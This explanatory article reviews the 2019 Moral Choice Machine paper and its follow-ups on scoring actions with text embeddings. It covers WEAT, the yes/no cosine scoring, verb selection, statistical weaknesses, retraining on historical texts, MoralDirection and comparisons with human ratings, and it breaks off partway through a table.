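# The Moral Choice Machine: Jentzsch and colleagues' 2019 paper on moral choices in text embeddings

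## The paper and the association tests it builds on

The Moral Choice Machine is a method for scoring actions such as "hug" or "murder". It turns a question like "Should I murder?" into a list of numbers and checks whether that list is closer to the one for a yes answer or a no answer. Four researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany introduced it in January 2019. Other researchers had already shown that software picks up stereotypes from ordinary text, such as linking women's names with family life. In *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Moral Choices*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) asked whether such text also contains people's views about which actions are acceptable. They concluded that it does. In a general-purpose language model with no special training in ethics, questions about smiling or hugging scored closer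 to yes than questions about murder or slander.

The paper is on pages 37–44 of the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which met in Honolulu on 27 and 28 January 2019. AIES, then in its second year, invited papers from psychologists, philosophers and lawyers as well as computer scientists. Sophie Jentzsch listed her address as the Institute of Psychology, and Patrick Schramowski listed his as the computer science department. Constantin Rothkopf belonged to psychology and Kristian Kersting to computer science, and both also belonged to the university's Centre for Cognitive Science.

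Two versions of the paper are in circulation, with identical abstracts but different titles. The official proceedings use the title above, while the copy on the conference's website puts the name of the method, *The Moral Choice Machine*, in front of it. The record at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence has the right title but the abstract of the earlier paper on stereotypes. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) later published a longer journal article called just *The Moral Choice Machine*.

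Jentzsch is the third of five authors on that article, and also on *BERT has a Moral Compass*, the first follow-up, from December 2019. On her web page *About Sophie*, she traces her interest in how people and learning machines affect each other to her 2018 master's thesis, which she wrote with a machine learning group at TU Darmstadt. Since 2019 she has worked at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), in its Institute for Software Technology. Her later research also examined what models absorb from text. In *Gender Bias in BERT* (2022), Jentzsch and Turan built film-review classifiers on top of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, and compared the ratings for male and female versions of the same review. They tested 63 models, covering seven public versions of BERT in nine training conditions each. Almost all the conditions produced a significant gender bias, which seemed to come from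 the public models rather than from the film reviews.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The work on stereotypes and the work on moral choices both depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a sentence. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text so that words with similar uses get similar lists. This relies on an idea older than the software. Bryson (2016), one of the researchers who found the stereotypes, describes it in a blog post as the hypothesis that a word's meaning is no more and no less than how people use it. If that is right, the words that appear around a word also reflect people's feelings about the thing it names, and its embedding will contain those feelings too.

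Suppose that each word had only two numbers, so that one could draw it as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Let "rose" be (3, 4), "joy" (4, 3) and "filth" (−4, 3). Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. One multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

$$\cos(\vec u,\vec v)=\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2}{|\vec u|\,|\vec v|}$$

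All three arrows have length 5. For "rose" and "joy" the result is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For "rose" and "filth" it is (−12 + 12)/25 = 0, so the arrows are at right angles and the words count as unrelated. Negative values, down to −1, mean that the arrows point in more or less opposite directions. Length makes no difference, so both results would stay the same if "rose" were (6, 8).

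Real embeddings work the same way but use more numbers, typically 300 per word. None of these numbers has a meaning a person could name, so researchers learn about a word by measuring the angle between its vector and the vectors of other words.

### From reaction times to word vectors

The method for choosing those other words comes from psychology. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998, is meant to measure attitudes that people can't or won't report. Participants use two keys to sort words as fast as they can. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In the next round, insects share a key with pleasant words instead. Most people are slower in the second round, and psychologists take the delay as a measure of how much more readily people associate flowers with pleasantness.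 The same procedure is used to measure attitudes to ethnic groups, with first names in place of flowers and insects.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, carried this over to text. Their article in the journal *Science* replaced the participants with word embeddings and the reaction times with cosine similarity, and they named the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). In a preprint of the same title, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) set out the mathematics. The core of it is a score for a single word *w* against two sets of attribute words, say a set *A* of pleasant words and a set *B* of unpleasant ones:

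$$s(w,A,B)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

In the two-number example, let *A* contain "joy" (4, 3) and "gift" (5, 0), and let *B* contain "filth" (−4, 3) and "poison" (−5, 0). The similarities of "rose" to the pleasant words are 0.96 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.78. Its similarities to the unpleasant words are 0 and −0.6, with a mean of −0.3. So "rose" scores 0.78 − (−0.3) = 1.08. A "wasp" at (−3, 4) would score −1.08. A positive score means that the word is closer to the pleasant set, and a negative score means that it is closer to the unpleasant set. Scores from real embeddings are far smaller, around 0.1 even for verbs with strong positive or negative associations.

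The full test compares two sets of such words, *X* (flowers) and *Y* (insects). The effect size *d* is the mean score of *X* minus the mean score of *Y*, divided by the standard deviation of all the words' scores. Because that standard deviation grows with the gap between the two sets, *d* can never go above 2. A value of 1.5 is therefore large, since it means the gap is more than twice the typical spread within a set. To get a p-value, the researchers divide the same words into two equal groups in every other possible way and count how often the difference is bigger than the one they observed.

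They ran the test on GloVe, a set of word embeddings that other researchers had computed from 840 billion words of web text. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50, and European American names as more pleasant than African American names, with an effect size of 1.41. Men's names lay closer to career words and women's names closer to family words, with an effect size of 1.81, compared with 0.72 for people taking the IAT. Mathematics lay closer to male words and the arts closer to female words, with an effect size of 1.06, compared with 0.82 for the 28,108 people who had taken the corresponding IAT online.

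In a related calculation, Caliskan and colleagues tested embeddings against facts instead of attitudes. They scored the names of 50 occupations by how strongly the embedding associated each one with women, then compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation, taken from American labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. "Bias" therefore has a broader meaning in this literature than in ordinary use, covering a harmless liking for flowers, a harmful prejudice about names and a fairly accurate picture of who works as a nurse. The method cannot distinguish between these because it measures only which words are associated with each other.

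Caliskan and colleagues warn that their effect sizes and p-values don't mean the same thing as those from the IAT, because their "subjects" are words, not people. An effect size of 1.81 in their test against 0.72 in the IAT is therefore no evidence that the web is more sexist than the people who took the IAT. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution about WEAT results, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

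That probably doesn't affect the Darmstadt paper much. Jentzsch and colleagues took over only the score for single words, and they used it to rank verbs from most pleasant to most unpleasant. If all the scores were too large by the same factor, the ranking would be the same. They also had some reason to trust the embedding they used, a model called Word2Vec that Google had built from news articles. Caliskan and colleagues had repeated all their tests on Word2Vec vectors from Google News and found significant effects every time.

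Jentzsch and colleagues openly build on the 2017 *Science* paper. Their title is the same except that "moral choices" replaces "biases". The *Science* abstract reports that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", and theirs reports the same imprints of "our social, ethical and even moral choices". They are claiming that text records people's approval and disapproval of actions, as it does their associations with flowers, names and nurses.

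### From words to sentences

Actions are harder to handle than flowers because a word embedding has one list of numbers for each word, whatever the word means in a given sentence. The list for "kill" has to serve for both killing people and killing time. Caliskan and colleagues had already run into similar problems. Their embedding had no entries for phrases, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer", and they threw out a fifth of their first names because some names, like Will, are also ordinary words. These problems are minor in a study of stereotypes but more serious in a study of moral judgment, because whether an action is acceptable so often depends on the words after the verb. TU Darmstadt's project page, *The Moral Choice Machine*, gives this as the reason for working with whole sentences.

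A sentence encoder is a program that gives a whole sentence one embedding. Jentzsch and her co-authors used the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which Google had released the year before. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes two variants, both of which turn any English text into a list of 512 numbers. The simpler one averages the embeddings of the words and of pairs of neighbouring words, then passes the average through a neural network. The other is a transformer, a network that represents each word based on all the other words and their order, then adds up these representations. The transformer is more accurate but slower. Jentzsch and her co-authors do not specify which variant they used.

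The training text came from Wikipedia, web news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums. Cer and colleagues trained each variant on several tasks at once. One task, adapted from earlier work, was to predict the sentences around a given sentence. Another used conversations, pairing an input with its response. The last used the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, in which people had labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "Supervised" in descriptions of the encoder refers to this last task, for which people supplied the right answers.

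The conversational task matters because Jentzsch and colleagues assumed that the better an answer fits a question, the higher the cosine similarity between their embeddings. A question and its answer don't mean the same thing, but training on questions and replies gives at least some reason to expect an encoder to place a question near a suitable answer. The evidence from Cer and colleagues concerns whether sentences that people judge similar in meaning get similar embeddings. The correlation with human judgments was 0.78 for the transformer and 0.72 for the simpler variant. These are good results, but they come from a test of paraphrase and provide little evidence about whether a reply such as "No, I should not" is the right answer to a question.

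(A technical footnote to this: Cer and colleagues got better results on average when they converted the cosine into an angle first, whereas the Darmstadt method uses the plain cosine. For a single question the choice can't change which of two answers is closer. It can change by how much, and so it could shift an average over several questions.)

Google's researchers also ran WEAT on the simpler variant of their encoder and set the effect sizes beside those for GloVe. A selection:

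| Comparison | GloVe | USE |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| Musical instruments or weapons, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| European American or African American names, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.41 | 0.36 |
| Men's or women's names, with career or family words | 1.81 | 0.02 |
| Mathematics or arts, with male or female words | 1.06 | 0.59 |
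| Science or arts, with male or female words | 1.24 | 0.24 |

USE associates flowers with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones almost as strongly as GloVe does. Most of the gender stereotypes are weaker in USE, and none of the three gender results in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Cer and colleagues attribute the differences to the training text and the mixture of tasks. The first two rows are encouraging for the Moral Choice Machine, because its verbs come from lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and USE separates pleasant things from unpleasant ones. The gender rows conflict with the results of Jentzsch and colleagues, who found strong stereotypes when they put questions about occupations to USE with "he" and "she" as answers, with "nurse" on one side and "president" on the other. Unless the two groups used different variants of the encoder, the discrepancy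 must come from the choice of words and the test method.

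## How the method picks verbs and scores them

To test whether text records moral opinion, Jentzsch and her co-authors needed actions that most people would agree about. They took the verbs with the strongest pleasant and unpleasant associations in a word embedding, rather than surveying people or writing a list themselves. After putting each verb into ten questions, they scored the questions with the sentence encoder. They reasoned that if two separately built embeddings sort the same verbs the same way, the sorting probably comes from something general in human text.

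### Choosing a hundred verbs

The Google News embedding covers three million words, many of them names or misspellings, so Jentzsch and colleagues used a reduced version with 300,000 words. They identified about 20,000 verbs in it using a long external list of verbs. They then calculated each verb's single-word WEAT score, which is its mean similarity to pleasant words minus its mean similarity to unpleasant ones. The 50 highest-scoring verbs became the "Dos" and the 50 lowest-scoring verbs became the "Don'ts".

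The pleasant and unpleasant words came from four earlier psychological studies. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues printed both lists, 46 pleasant words and 55 unpleasant ones, in *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019). Some of the words concern conduct, such as "honest", "loyal", "abuse" and "humiliate". But the pleasant list also contains "sunrise", "diamond" and "vacation", and the unpleasant list contains "cancer", "poverty" and "accident". A verb can therefore get a high score because people use it when writing about holidays, or a low score because they use it when writing about disease.

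That probably explains the odder results. The Dos include "brunch", "picnic", "sightsee", "twinkle" and "purl" (a knitting stitch), but not "help" or "forgive". The Don'ts include "suppurate" (to ooze pus), "miscount" and "exculpate" (to clear someone of blame). Jentzsch and colleagues attribute the inclusion of "exculpate" to its connection with wrongdoing. "Rearrest" is also a Don't, and the unpleasant list contains "jail", "prison" and "punishment". The paper describes the negative verbs as "commonly agreed Don'ts", although "steal", "lie" and "cheat" are not among them.

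There is also some circularity. Eleven of the 50 Dos are themselves in the list of pleasant words: "joy", "pleasure", "gift", "love", "gentle", "glory", "snuggle", "cuddle", "hug", "caress" and "cheer". Six of the Don'ts are in the unpleasant list: "poison", "bad", "murder", "assault", "stink" and "pollute". A word's cosine similarity to itself is 1, so "gift" gets 1/46, or about 0.022, just for being on the list, out of a total score of 0.130. For "murder" the bonus is 1/55, or about 0.018, out of 0.114. That isn't enough to lift a neutral word into the top 50, where the scores are around 0.1, but it could decide cases near the cut-off. (It did not help "kill", which is on the unpleasant list and still isn't one of the Don'ts.)

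Jentzsch and colleagues checked their verbs against AFINN, a list of words rated from −5 for very negative to +5 for very positive. The Dos had a mean rating of 1.12 and the Don'ts −0.90, a highly significant difference. Those means include many zeros because the researchers counted every verb missing from AFINN as neutral, and AFINN has only 24 of the Dos and 19 of the Don'ts. For the verbs in AFINN, the means were 2.34 and −2.37.

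The agreement is good, but it concerns valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a word sounds. Nielsen (2011), in *A new ANEW*, built AFINN to measure the mood of Twitter posts, starting with posts about the 2009 UN climate conference. He rated all the words himself, and only for valence. For psychological studies of language, he recommended an older list because several people had validated its ratings. So the AFINN check confirms that verbs chosen for their pleasant associations are pleasant words, but not that they name things people ought to do.

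### From a question to a score

The scoring step replaces the word lists with two opposite answers. For a question with embedding *q*, a yes answer *a* and a no answer *b*, the score is

$$\text{score}=\cos(\vec q,\vec a)-\cos(\vec q,\vec b)$$

A positive score means that the question is closer to yes, and a negative score means that it is closer to no. Jentzsch and colleagues used ten questions, which range from permission to manners:

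| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it okay to …? | Yes, it is. / No, it is not. |
| Should I …? | Yes, you should. / No, you should not. |
| Shall I …? | Yes, you shall. / No, you shall not. |
| May I …? | Yes, you may. / No, you may not. |
| Is it allowed to …? | Yes, it is. / No, it is not. |
| Is it recommended to …? | Yes, it is. / No, it is not. |
| Is it desired to …? | Yes, it is. / No, it is not. |
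| Is it polite to …? | Yes, it is. / No, it is not. |
| Is it good behaviour to …? | Yes, it is. / No, it is not. |
| Is it exemplary to …? | Yes, it is. / No, it is not. |

The abstract has "Yes, I should", but the table of templates has "Yes, you should". The longer 2020 article, *The Moral Choice Machine*, explains why the method uses so many questions. "Is it okay to" and "Is it recommended to" can have different answers for the same action, so combining the questions makes the result depend less on any one of them.

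For "murder", the first question is "Is it okay to murder?" The encoder embeds this question and its two answers separately. Suppose the question's cosine similarity is 0.40 to "Yes, it is." and 0.45 to "No, it is not." (These figures are invented, since the paper gives only combined scores.) The question's score is then 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. The program does the same for "Should I murder?" and the other eight questions, then combines the ten differences. The published score for "murder" is −0.515. For "smile", where most questions should be closer to yes, it is 0.348.

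A little algebra makes it clearer what the formula measures. If all three vectors are scaled to length 1, a cosine is just the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and the score becomes

$$\vec q\cdot\vec a-\vec q\cdot\vec b=\vec q\cdot(\vec a-\vec b)$$

The score therefore depends only on the difference between the two answers, *a* − *b*. It measures how far the question points along the line from no to yes. Seven of the ten questions share the same pair of answers and so use the same line, which makes the ten questions less independent than they look. The score can never be larger than the length of *a* − *b*. If the two answers had a cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, that length would be √0.2, or about 0.45, and only a question pointing exactly along the line would score that high.

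### Sum or average?

In the abstract, the overall score is the sum of the ten differences, but in the method section and the conclusion it is their average. The strength of the effect depends on which is right, since −0.515 would be a huge average difference between two cosines but a small one per question if it is the sum over ten questions.

The 2019 scores are most likely sums over the ten questions. When Schramowski and colleagues reran the method on the same encoder eleven months later, they reported −0.051 for "murder" and 0.034 for "smile". For 19 of the 20 verbs in the 2019 results table, the follow-up score is a tenth of the original, truncated to three decimal places. The exception is "harm", which went from −0.730 to −0.064. The factor of ten is unlikely to be a coincidence, since averaging over ten questions instead of summing would divide each score by ten, but neither paper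 mentions a change of scale. The 2020 article seems to mix the two scales. Its abstract defines the score as a mean, and the article puts the dividing line between Dos and Don'ts at −0.02, but it repeats the group means from the 2019 paper, which are ten times too large for that scale.

If this is right, the typical question about murder is only about 0.05 closer to no than to yes. This may be partly because embeddings handle negation badly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose text embeddings fail a simple similarity test for negation. An encoder with that weakness would place "Yes, it is." and "No, it is not." close together, and by the algebra above, the score would then have to be small.

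A small difference can still be reliable. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the order of the verbs, the correlations or the significance tests, so the statistical results below hold on either reading.

### The check on occupations

Before scoring the verbs, Jentzsch and colleagues tried the same formula on gender stereotypes. They put occupations into four questions, such as "Was the plumber here today?", and compared the answers "Yes, he was." and "Yes, she was." A positive score means the question is closer to the "she" answer. "Nurse" scored 0.724 and "receptionist" 0.817, while "plumber" scored −0.575 and "president" −0.576. They took these results as confirmation that the method can find known associations.

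Some of the entries are weak evidence of a stereotype. "Waitress" has the highest score, 0.840, but "waitress" and "hostess" both refer to women by definition. "Nurse" and "plumber" are better examples because neither word specifies a gender.

These results seemed to conflict with Google's own tests of the encoder, which found almost no link between women's names and family words. The use of whole sentences is a likely explanation. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran the names test twice on the simpler, averaging variant of the encoder. With single words they got an effect size of 0.02, as Google had. When they put the same words into bland sentences such as "This is Katie.", the effect size rose to 0.83 and was significant. A difference between the encoder's two variants can't explain the conflict, because Google tested the averaging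 variant and the 2020 article states that the basic experiments used it too. The article adds that the transformer variant gave only slightly different moral scores.

That supports the occupation results, but it also shows that a lot can depend on a few filler words. May and colleagues found other inconsistencies across the seven encoders they tested. They warned that results may not carry over to other words and sentences, and that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for some of these models.

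The method's success with occupations also doesn't guarantee success with moral questions, because "he" and "she" have a lot of content, while the moral answers differ only in "yes", "no" and "not". If the occupation scores are also sums, "nurse" averages 0.18 per question, more than three times the 0.05 for "murder". If they are averages, the contrast is even greater.

### The scores of the hundred verbs

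Jentzsch and colleagues then scored all 100 verbs. These are the ten Dos with the highest scores and the ten Don'ts with the lowest:

| Do | WEAT | Score | Don't | WEAT | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smile | 0.116 | 0.348 | negative | −0.101 | −0.763 |
| sightsee | 0.090 | 0.281 | harm | −0.110 | −0.730 |
| cheer | 0.094 | 0.277 | damage | −0.105 | −0.664 |
| celebrate | 0.114 | 0.264 | slander | −0.108 | −0.600 |
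| picnic | 0.093 | 0.260 | slur | −0.109 | −0.569 |
| snuggle | 0.108 | 0.238 | rot | −0.099 | −0.551 |
| hug | 0.115 | 0.233 | contaminate | −0.102 | −0.544 |
| brunch | 0.103 | 0.225 | brutalise | −0.118 | −0.529 |
| gift | 0.130 | 0.186 | poison | −0.131 | −0.520 |
| serenade | 0.094 | 0.186 | murder | −0.114 | −0.515 |

The mean was −0.007 for the Dos and −0.369 for the Don'ts, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.17. A t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the gap that chance would typically produce, gave *t* = 10.20, a value that would be very unlikely by chance alone.

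The order within the table is harder to defend as a moral ranking. The worst "action" is "negative", which hardly anyone uses as a verb. A question containing "negative" may well be close to the answer "No, it is not" because "negative" and "no" are related in meaning. "Rot" scores worse than "murder". "Torture", "slaughter" and "assault" are also among the 50 Don'ts but not in the bottom ten, so they too must have milder scores than "rot". On the positive side, "brunch" and "picnic" score higher than "thank" and "comfort".

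Jentzsch and colleagues put more weight on a correlation. Across the 100 verbs, the WEAT score from the word embedding and the moral bias score from the sentence encoder correlate at *r* = 0.73. That sounds as if the two methods agree about how good or bad each verb is. But a correlation of about this size follows from the gap between the two groups alone. Jentzsch and colleagues did not make the following calculation, but it needs only their published figures. If every Do counts as 1 and every Don't as 0, the correlation between group and score is

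$$r=\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+n-2}}=\frac{10.20}{\sqrt{10.20^2+98}}\approx 0.72$$

The list a verb came from therefore predicts its score almost as well as its exact WEAT score does. The exact WEAT scores could add little because they vary so little within each list. In the table above, all the Dos lie between 0.090 and 0.130 and all the Don'ts between −0.099 and −0.131. No verbs fall between these two ranges because the selection left out the other 19,900 or so verbs.

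Saccenti (2023) shows the same effect with simulated data in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*. He generated two groups of 100 points with different means. Within each group the two variables were unrelated, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.08, but when he pooled the groups the correlation was 0.76. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also lists pooled groups as a source of spurious correlations.

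This doesn't prove that the two methods disagree within the groups, only that *r* = 0.73 is very little evidence that they agree. The printed verb lists give no sign of it either. They are supposed to run from the strongest association to the weakest, so if the rankings matched, the verbs at the head of each list should have the most extreme moral scores. Of the ten highest-scoring Dos, only "gift" is among the first ten in its list, and of the ten lowest-scoring Don'ts, only "poison" is. Chance alone would put about two there in each case. (The printed order is only a rough guide, though. "Hug" is 40th, just behind "sightsee", despite having a higher WEAT score.)

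The sign of the score is a problem too. The formula defines a score above zero as yes and a score below zero as no. The 50 Dos have a mean of −0.007, so their scores add up to about −0.35. The ten best add up to 2.498, so the other 40 must total about −2.85, an average of −0.07. (This calculation isn't in the paper either.) Many of the supposed Dos are therefore closer to no than to yes, which taken literally means one shouldn't do them.

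Jentzsch and colleagues deal with this by moving the dividing line from zero to around −0.2, where they observe the boundary between the groups, in line with the overall mean of −0.188. This divides these 100 verbs better than zero does, but they chose the line using the same verbs. It also depends on having equal numbers of Dos and Don'ts. With 80 typical Dos and 20 typical Don'ts, the overall mean would have been about −0.08. A new verb with a score of −0.1 would then count as a Don't, but it counts as a Do under the published line. Scoring a large sample of ordinary verbs would have given a better estimate of the neutral score.

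The scores separate the two groups of verbs well. If the scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve, a cutoff at −0.188 would put about 85 of the 100 verbs on the correct side. Both embeddings separate the same two groups, even though one was built from news articles to represent single words and the other from a mixture of web text to represent sentences, and the second embedding's scores came only from comparisons with yes and no answers. This is a real finding, but it may not be about morality, because Jentzsch and colleagues selected the verbs only by how pleasant they were.

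## Phrases, other texts and human ratings

Jentzsch and colleagues used a sentence encoder to take a verb's context into account. Their best-known example is that it is fine to kill time but objectionable to kill living beings. However, the 2019 paper gives no score for "kill time" and no human ratings of any action. The same group published both over the next two years.

### Phrases

The 2019 evidence about context is a small table of open questions. For these, the researchers dropped the comparison between yes and no and ranked possible answers by their plain cosine similarity to the question:

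| Question | Answers, with cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| What to put in the toaster? | bread 0.62, old pizza 0.49, my hamster 0.39 |
| What is good behaviour? | Love your parents 0.29, Do charitable work 0.25, Rob a bank 0.10 |
| What am I afraid of? | clowns 0.48, terrorists 0.35, hairdresser 0.09 |

Relatedness is enough to explain the sensible-looking order in each row, because a plain cosine measures how related two texts are. People write about bread and toasters together far more often than about hamsters and toasters. The hamster also scores higher than loving your parents does as an example of good behaviour, so these numbers can't be degrees of approval. In the 2020 article, Schramowski and colleagues added a fourth answer to each question. For "What is good behaviour?" they added "skip school", which scored 0.22, almost as much as charitable work, presumably because school and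 behaviour often come up together.

The 2020 article also applies the proper yes/no score to phrases. Its scale is a tenth of the 2019 one, and the line between Dos and Don'ts is at about −0.02. "Kill time" now scores 0.009 and "kill people" −0.047, with "kill a killer", "kill mosquitos" and plain "kill" between them, in that order.

That is roughly the order most people would choose. But "steal time" and "waste time" also score just above zero, at 0.003 and 0.002, so the encoder may not have captured the idiom "kill time" at all. Perhaps the word "time" raises the score of whatever verb comes before it.

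Other phrases fit moral opinion much less well:

| Phrase | Score |
|---|---|
| Smile to a murderer | 0.006 |
| Torture prisoners | 0.003 |
| Have a gun to kill people | −0.039 |
| Go to church | −0.040 |
| Be vegetarian | −0.046 |
| Marry a man | −0.047 |
| Kill people | −0.047 |
| Eat meat | −0.049 |
| Pursue the truth | −0.049 |
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Trust a machine | −0.058 |
| Eat animal products | −0.061 |

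The December 2019 follow-up by Schramowski and colleagues has nearly the same figures for this encoder, with "eat meat" at −0.049, "pursue the truth" at −0.048 and "kill people" at −0.047. The three scores are practically tied, with "kill people" the least negative.

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list "torture prisoners" among the Dos and ask whether that can be right, and they call the ranking of unrelated actions questionable because eating animal products scores worse than killing people. They couldn't trace the causes because Google has not released the encoder's training text. They have more confidence in rankings of different contexts for the same verb, but those results are also mixed. They write in the article's abstract that "one might not eat dirt", but their ranking of things to eat puts dirt above bread.

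They also found a way to fool the method, by adding kind adjectives to a harmful action:

| Phrase | Score |
|---|---|
| harm people | −0.058 |
| harm good people | −0.035 |
| harm good and nice people | −0.0261 |
| harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.0213 |
| harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | 0.0191 |

The last phrase scores higher than "kill time" or "go to the cinema", although harming good people is no better than harming people in general, and many would call it worse. The article doesn't explain why, but the encoder's design suggests a reason. These experiments used the variant of USE that averages word embeddings, so each pleasant adjective pulls the average towards pleasant text and makes "harm" count for less. Even a neutral word can raise the score, since "harm" alone scores −0.073 and "harm people" scores −0.058.

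Negation is another weakness. Kassner and Schütze showed in 2019 that language models of the time were about as likely to produce the negation of a fact as the fact itself. Schramowski and colleagues report the same problem in their own method but give no scores for it. This is serious for moral questions because "not" can reverse the answer.

### Retraining the encoder on other texts

If the scores reflect the opinions in a body of text, different texts should produce different scores. To test this, Schramowski and colleagues took Google's pretrained transformer variant of USE and trained it further on one collection of texts at a time. Each retraining ran for a million steps on two tasks like those in Google's own training: predicting neighbouring sentences and classifying labelled examples.

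The collections were:

- digitised books from the British Library, from 1510 to 1899, in three periods
- Reuters news from 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09
- a mixture of religious texts (including the Bible and the Quran) and the constitutions of 193 countries

The texts range from about 107,000 sentences for the 1987 news to 231 million for the nineteenth-century books. After each retraining, the researchers scored and ranked the same set of about 125 phrases.

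In the news texts, "become a good parent" rose from third in 1987 to first in 1996–97, then fell to ninth in 2008–09, when "go to work" and "go to school" were second and third. "Go to church" ranked 11th in the religious and constitutional texts but 57th in the nineteenth-century books. Schramowski and colleagues take these differences as evidence that the method can track moral change over time and compare cultures.

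Other results in the same tables make that hard to accept. In the books from 1510 to 1699, a period of intense religious writing, "torture myself" and "torture my friend" ranked second and third, while "go to church" ranked 110th. In the religious and constitutional texts, "kill people" ranked 67th and "be moral" 121st. Even the lowest-scoring phrase in those texts, "go to sleep", had a positive score, so going by the sign alone, nothing on the list would count as forbidden. In the news from 2008–09, "kill time" ranked first.

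Scores also changed for actions that a collection never mentions, which is a more basic problem. The researchers marked each phrase whose verb and context never occurred together within two consecutive sentences. Four of the top five phrases for the 1987 news have this mark. The verb "divorce" doesn't occur in that collection, yet "divorce my wife" ranked 123rd. "Travel to Germany" came second in the religious and constitutional texts, where the combination never occurs.

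Retraining changes parameters that the encoder uses for every sentence, so the embedding of a phrase can move even if the new text doesn't contain it. The encoder also keeps some of what it learned from Google's web text, so a score after retraining reflects the old text, the new text and side effects of the training. Some of the shifts may reflect real differences in opinion, but we can't tell which ones from the rankings alone. Retraining several times on the same books, with the sentences in a different order each time, would at least show how far the ranks move by chance.

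### A better encoder

The December 2019 paper, *BERT has a Moral Compass*, kept the questions and answers but replaced USE with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had modified so that cosine similarity would work well for comparing sentence embeddings. The correlation between the moral scores of the Dos and Don'ts and their WEAT scores rose from 0.73 to 0.88.

The gap between the two groups of verbs accounts for most of the 0.88 correlation obtained with Sentence-BERT, as it did for the 0.73 with USE. With Sentence-BERT, the Dos have a mean of 0.041 and the Don'ts a mean of −0.163, with standard deviations of 0.064 and 0.053. These figures give a *t* of about 17.4, and the gap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.87. The correlation is higher than with USE because Sentence-BERT separates the groups more cleanly. Their means are about three and a half standard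 deviations apart, compared with about two for USE. The Dos also have a positive average, which they did not have with USE.

The order within the groups reflects morality no better than before. The worst verb is now "disarticulate" (to take apart at the joints), and "miscount" is among the ten worst, while "murder" isn't. Among phrases, the worst is "waste time", and "kill people" isn't in the bottom ten. A higher correlation with WEAT is also a questionable goal for a moral score, since WEAT measures pleasantness.

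### MoralDirection

The same paper contains a first version of another method that doesn't use the yes and no answers. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) developed it fully in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* and named it MoralDirection. The 2021 paper's authors include Jentzsch's three co-authors from 2019, but not Jentzsch.

The method starts with 64 verbs, mostly very positive or very negative ones such as "thank" and "murder", plus some neutral ones such as "go". A program puts each verb into the ten question templates and averages the ten embeddings, which leaves one point per verb. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the line along which a set of points is most spread out. The score of any phrase is its position along that line:

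$$\text{score}(\vec u)=\vec u\cdot\vec m$$

Here *u* is the phrase's embedding and *m* is a vector of length 1 that points along the line.

Suppose again that embeddings had only two numbers, with "thank" at (6, 8), "smile" at (3, 4), "harm" at (−3, −4) and "murder" at (−6, −8). These points lie on one line through the origin, and *m* is (0.6, 0.8). "Murder" then scores −3.6 − 6.4 = −10. A new phrase, "help a thief", at (−5, 0) scores −3. The researchers divide all scores by the largest one, ignoring its sign, so that they run from −1 to 1. Here "murder" gets −1 and "help a thief" gets −0.3.

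In the example, the line accounts for all the variation between the verbs. With real embeddings, it accounts for 25.64% in BERT and only 12.11% in USE. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that USE has no single clear moral direction and continued with BERT. BERT's share is large for one line in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but they are wrong to describe it as the majority of the variance.

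PCA receives no labels saying which verbs are good or bad. It finds a line from good to bad because the researchers gave it verbs that differ mainly in that respect. To test how much this matters, they repeated the analysis three times with 64 verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English verbs. Two of the random sets gave moderate correlations with human ratings, 0.64 and 0.60, and the third gave none, −0.01. A completely different set of Dos and Don'ts produced almost the same scores as the original set (*r* = 0.92). The direction is therefore stable when researchers choose verbs with strong positive and negative associations, but it isn't the main way in which verbs in general differ.

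### Comparison with human ratings

The 2021 paper compared the scores with people's answers. Participants answered yes or no to 117 questions, such as "Should I steal money?" One group was 29 students in Darmstadt, and the other was 234 people from ten countries, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The human score for an action is 1 if everyone said yes, −1 if everyone said no and 0 if they split evenly. MoralDirection's scores correlated with the students' answers at *r* = 0.78 and with the online group's at *r* = 0.79.

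This is much better evidence than a correlation with WEAT, because the comparison is with people's opinions about actions. Some of the agreement comes from easy contrasts, like greeting guests and killing people. A selection of the scores shows where the method does well and where it fails:

| Action | MoralDirection | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my guests | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
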